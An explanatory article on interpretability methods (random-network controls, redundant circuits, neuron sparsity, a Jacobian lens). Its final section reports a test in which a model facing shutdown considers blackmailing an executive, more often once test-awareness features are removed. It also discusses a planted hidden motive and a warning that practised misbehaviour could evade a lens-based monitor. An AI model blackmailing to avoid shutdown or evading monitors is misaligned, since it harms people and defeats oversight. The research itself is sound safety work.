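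Next, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to replace its choice with a different one by changing the activations at every token. When they swapped only the small part, the new choice reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the large part, adjusted to the same strength, this happened in 5%. So most of a working "soccer" direction may have little effect on whether the model says "soccer". A researcher who had only the whole direction could read it and steer with it but would not know which part affected the model's answer.

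One reader of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay also questioned representation engineering's usual assumption that a concept has the same direction in every context. The direction might shift, especially when a text is ambiguous or involves a conflict. If so, a direction for honesty would be least reliable in the situations where people most wanted to use it.

### What if several circuits fit?

Circuits can also mislead, because more than one may seem to explain the same behaviour. Suppose a network should output "yes" when exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true. One circuit could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Another could check for A without B and for B without A, and output "yes" if it finds either. If the network contains both circuits, researchers can isolate either one and get the right answer every time, so whichever they find first will look like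 the explanation.

This matters for safety because a developer could find and disable one circuit for a dangerous behaviour while a second circuit still produces it. Méloux and colleagues think the problem is common, since large networks have many redundant paths. In exhaustive studies of very small networks, researchers found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Many remained even when the researchers kept only the most accurate circuits, and then only the smallest of those.

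Probes and SAEs have a related problem because many different patterns can fit the same data. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT, an early language model, with random parameters. A simple probe on its activations could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but different words still produced different activations, which the probe could use. Representation engineering is open to the same mistake, because it also starts by looking for a pattern that separates two sets of texts.

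In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs, training them on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random parameters. In many settings, the standard quality scores and automatic explanations did not reliably distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. A high score for readable features is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has found out what a model learned. SAE features in trained models may still be meaningful. For example, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that makes a model talk about the bridge has passed a test that no random network could pass.

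Méloux and colleagues' remedy starts with running the same analysis on randomised networks and counting how many do as well as the real one. If B is the number of randomised networks and k is the number that score at least as high, the chance of getting such a result without any real effect is about

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real score, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. The comparison also gives a more accurate estimate of how large an effect is. Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and probes on random networks are right 66% of the time. Training then accounts for only four of the probe's 20 points above chance. Some versions of the check, such as shuffling the labels, take very little compute even for large models.

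Beating random networks is a low bar, because it doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. For that, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer and measure its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

Here e is the explanation and D measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them. They can also ask harder questions, such as what happens if someone forces one of the intermediate values to change. The two circuits for A and B give the same final answers, but they may predict different results in that case. Adding questions can rule out explanations that had fitted perfectly.

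These checks are still needed when a method performs well on a practical task, because a benchmark without a random comparison can also produce false discoveries. DeepMind's proxy tasks therefore need the same controls as any circuit study. Funders could ask for these controls at almost no cost, though Méloux and colleagues would exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas rather than test them.

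### Are neurons the right parts after all?

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) describes finding the right unit of analysis as a central goal of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers began with single neurons, then moved to directions because many neurons seemed to represent several concepts. In autumn 2026, Goodfire's researchers argued that this move was partly a mistake.

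Cammarata's main evidence from image networks comes from retraining InceptionV1, the old model in which researchers first studied circuits. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, and many people blamed superposition. Cammarata retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

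Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion in language models comes from neurons that gradually extend an old role. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call its roles unrelated. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role and about another 7% have two related ones.

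Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a similar model have most of their effect when they are strongly active, above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. This helps explain why the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations. The neurons' descriptions are also most accurate when the neurons are strongly active.

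Two other teams' findings support parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so people could interpret them, but no single neuron stored it. This is fairly close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect of a complex system.

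The number of neurons involved is a bigger difficulty. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each had to keep per token if its prediction error could rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the results were:

| Model size | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
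| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The larger model needs about 20 times as many neurons, although they make up a smaller share of its total. Reading the 286,000 descriptions for a single token at one per second would take more than three days. In practice, researchers would look only at the neurons that matter to a particular question, and an AI could do most of the reading. But even clear descriptions don't amount to an explanation until somebody groups them into something shorter.

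Goodfire's figure for the model it tested is also low partly because it leaves out one part of the model. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, and the calculation omits an expert, or small feed-forward layer, that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than about 8%.

The choice of text may matter just as much. testingthewaters suggests repeating the work on gibberish, on jailbreaks and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These tests are harder than ordinary text and more relevant to safety, because people want to understand models mainly in situations nobody anticipated. Until someone runs them, the neuron results are a good reason to fund more work on neurons, but they don't resolve the complaint about complexity.

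### The Jacobian lens

The two approaches have started to overlap. In a comment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, a researcher described fine-tuning a small Llama model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. The training added 15 features, and removing any one of 13 of them barely changed the model's predictions. The researcher then grouped features that tended to be active together, and three of the groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is a single result from one model, but the researcher used a bottom-up tool to find the sort of broad pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

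Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a much larger example, and was used to get the 2026 results on removing activations and splitting concept directions. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to use that token, immediately or later. A long word may therefore not have a pattern of its own. Researchers can then take any activation in the middle of the network and get a ranked list of the tokens it makes more likely.

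To build the lens, they measure how a tiny change in an activation at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. Mathematicians call the table of these effects a Jacobian. The result for one prompt would mix the general meaning of a pattern with its use in that prompt, so the researchers average over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final activation / change in middle activation)

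Suppose each activation were a single number. If raising the middle activation by 0.01 raised the final one by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03 in three texts, the effects would be 2, 4 and 3, and J would be 3. In a real model, J is a large grid of such numbers. The researchers multiply an activation h by J, rescale the result, and pass it to W, the part of the model that normally turns final activations into scores for words:

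word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

The older logit lens skips J and treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the final layer. This works fairly well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model represents things differently than it does in the final layer.

The words on the list are often in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When a model reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the list includes "ERROR", according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

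### Does the model use the words on the list?

To test whether "spider" was a real step in the reasoning, the researchers measured the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activation, swapped the two values, and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the middle step for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

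Swapping the animals took effect at noticeably earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "ant" pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "6", both swaps should work at the same layers.

The same edit can affect several tasks. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently.

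The lens misses a lot of what a model does. Its patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations, and the model typically uses only about 25 of them at a time. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question about it, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the words of the question. The model said the language was French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model clearly had other information about the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

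The researchers also traced these patterns back to individual components. They disabled the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that seemed best at passing the patterns from one word to another. This reduced how often the model could identify a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations from 54% of trials to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. The two levels can support each other, as they did here when the researchers used a list of words to decide what to look for and an experiment on heads helped to show how the information moves.

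### From legs and capitals to blackmail

Anthropic tried the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lists included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for about 30 words related to tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

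Removing the word "fake" may only have stopped the model from writing it, and the written reasoning then went in a different direction. The unaltered runs offer some evidence against this. In about 52 of them the model never mentioned a test, and it never attempted blackmail in those runs. If not mentioning the test were enough to cause blackmail at the later rate of 7%, we would expect about four attempts. So the model may have recognised the test in those runs without writing it down. But in most of the altered runs it still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

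The researchers also used the lens on the model with a planted motive from Anthropic's auditing game. At the start of the model's answers, even to a question like 17 times 23, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the motive, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the trained model at the same point. An auditor could plausibly have noticed such odd words. However, this model was trained on many invented documents about biased reward models, which may have made those words unusually prominent. A motive that developed during ordinary training might be harder to see.

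The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. In October, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor lists. It finds the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Better averaging will not help with behaviour that bypasses these patterns, as writing in Spanish did. The researchers warn that a model could become so practised at some kinds of misbehaviour that the misbehaviour bypasses the patterns too, and a monitor that relied on the lens would miss it.
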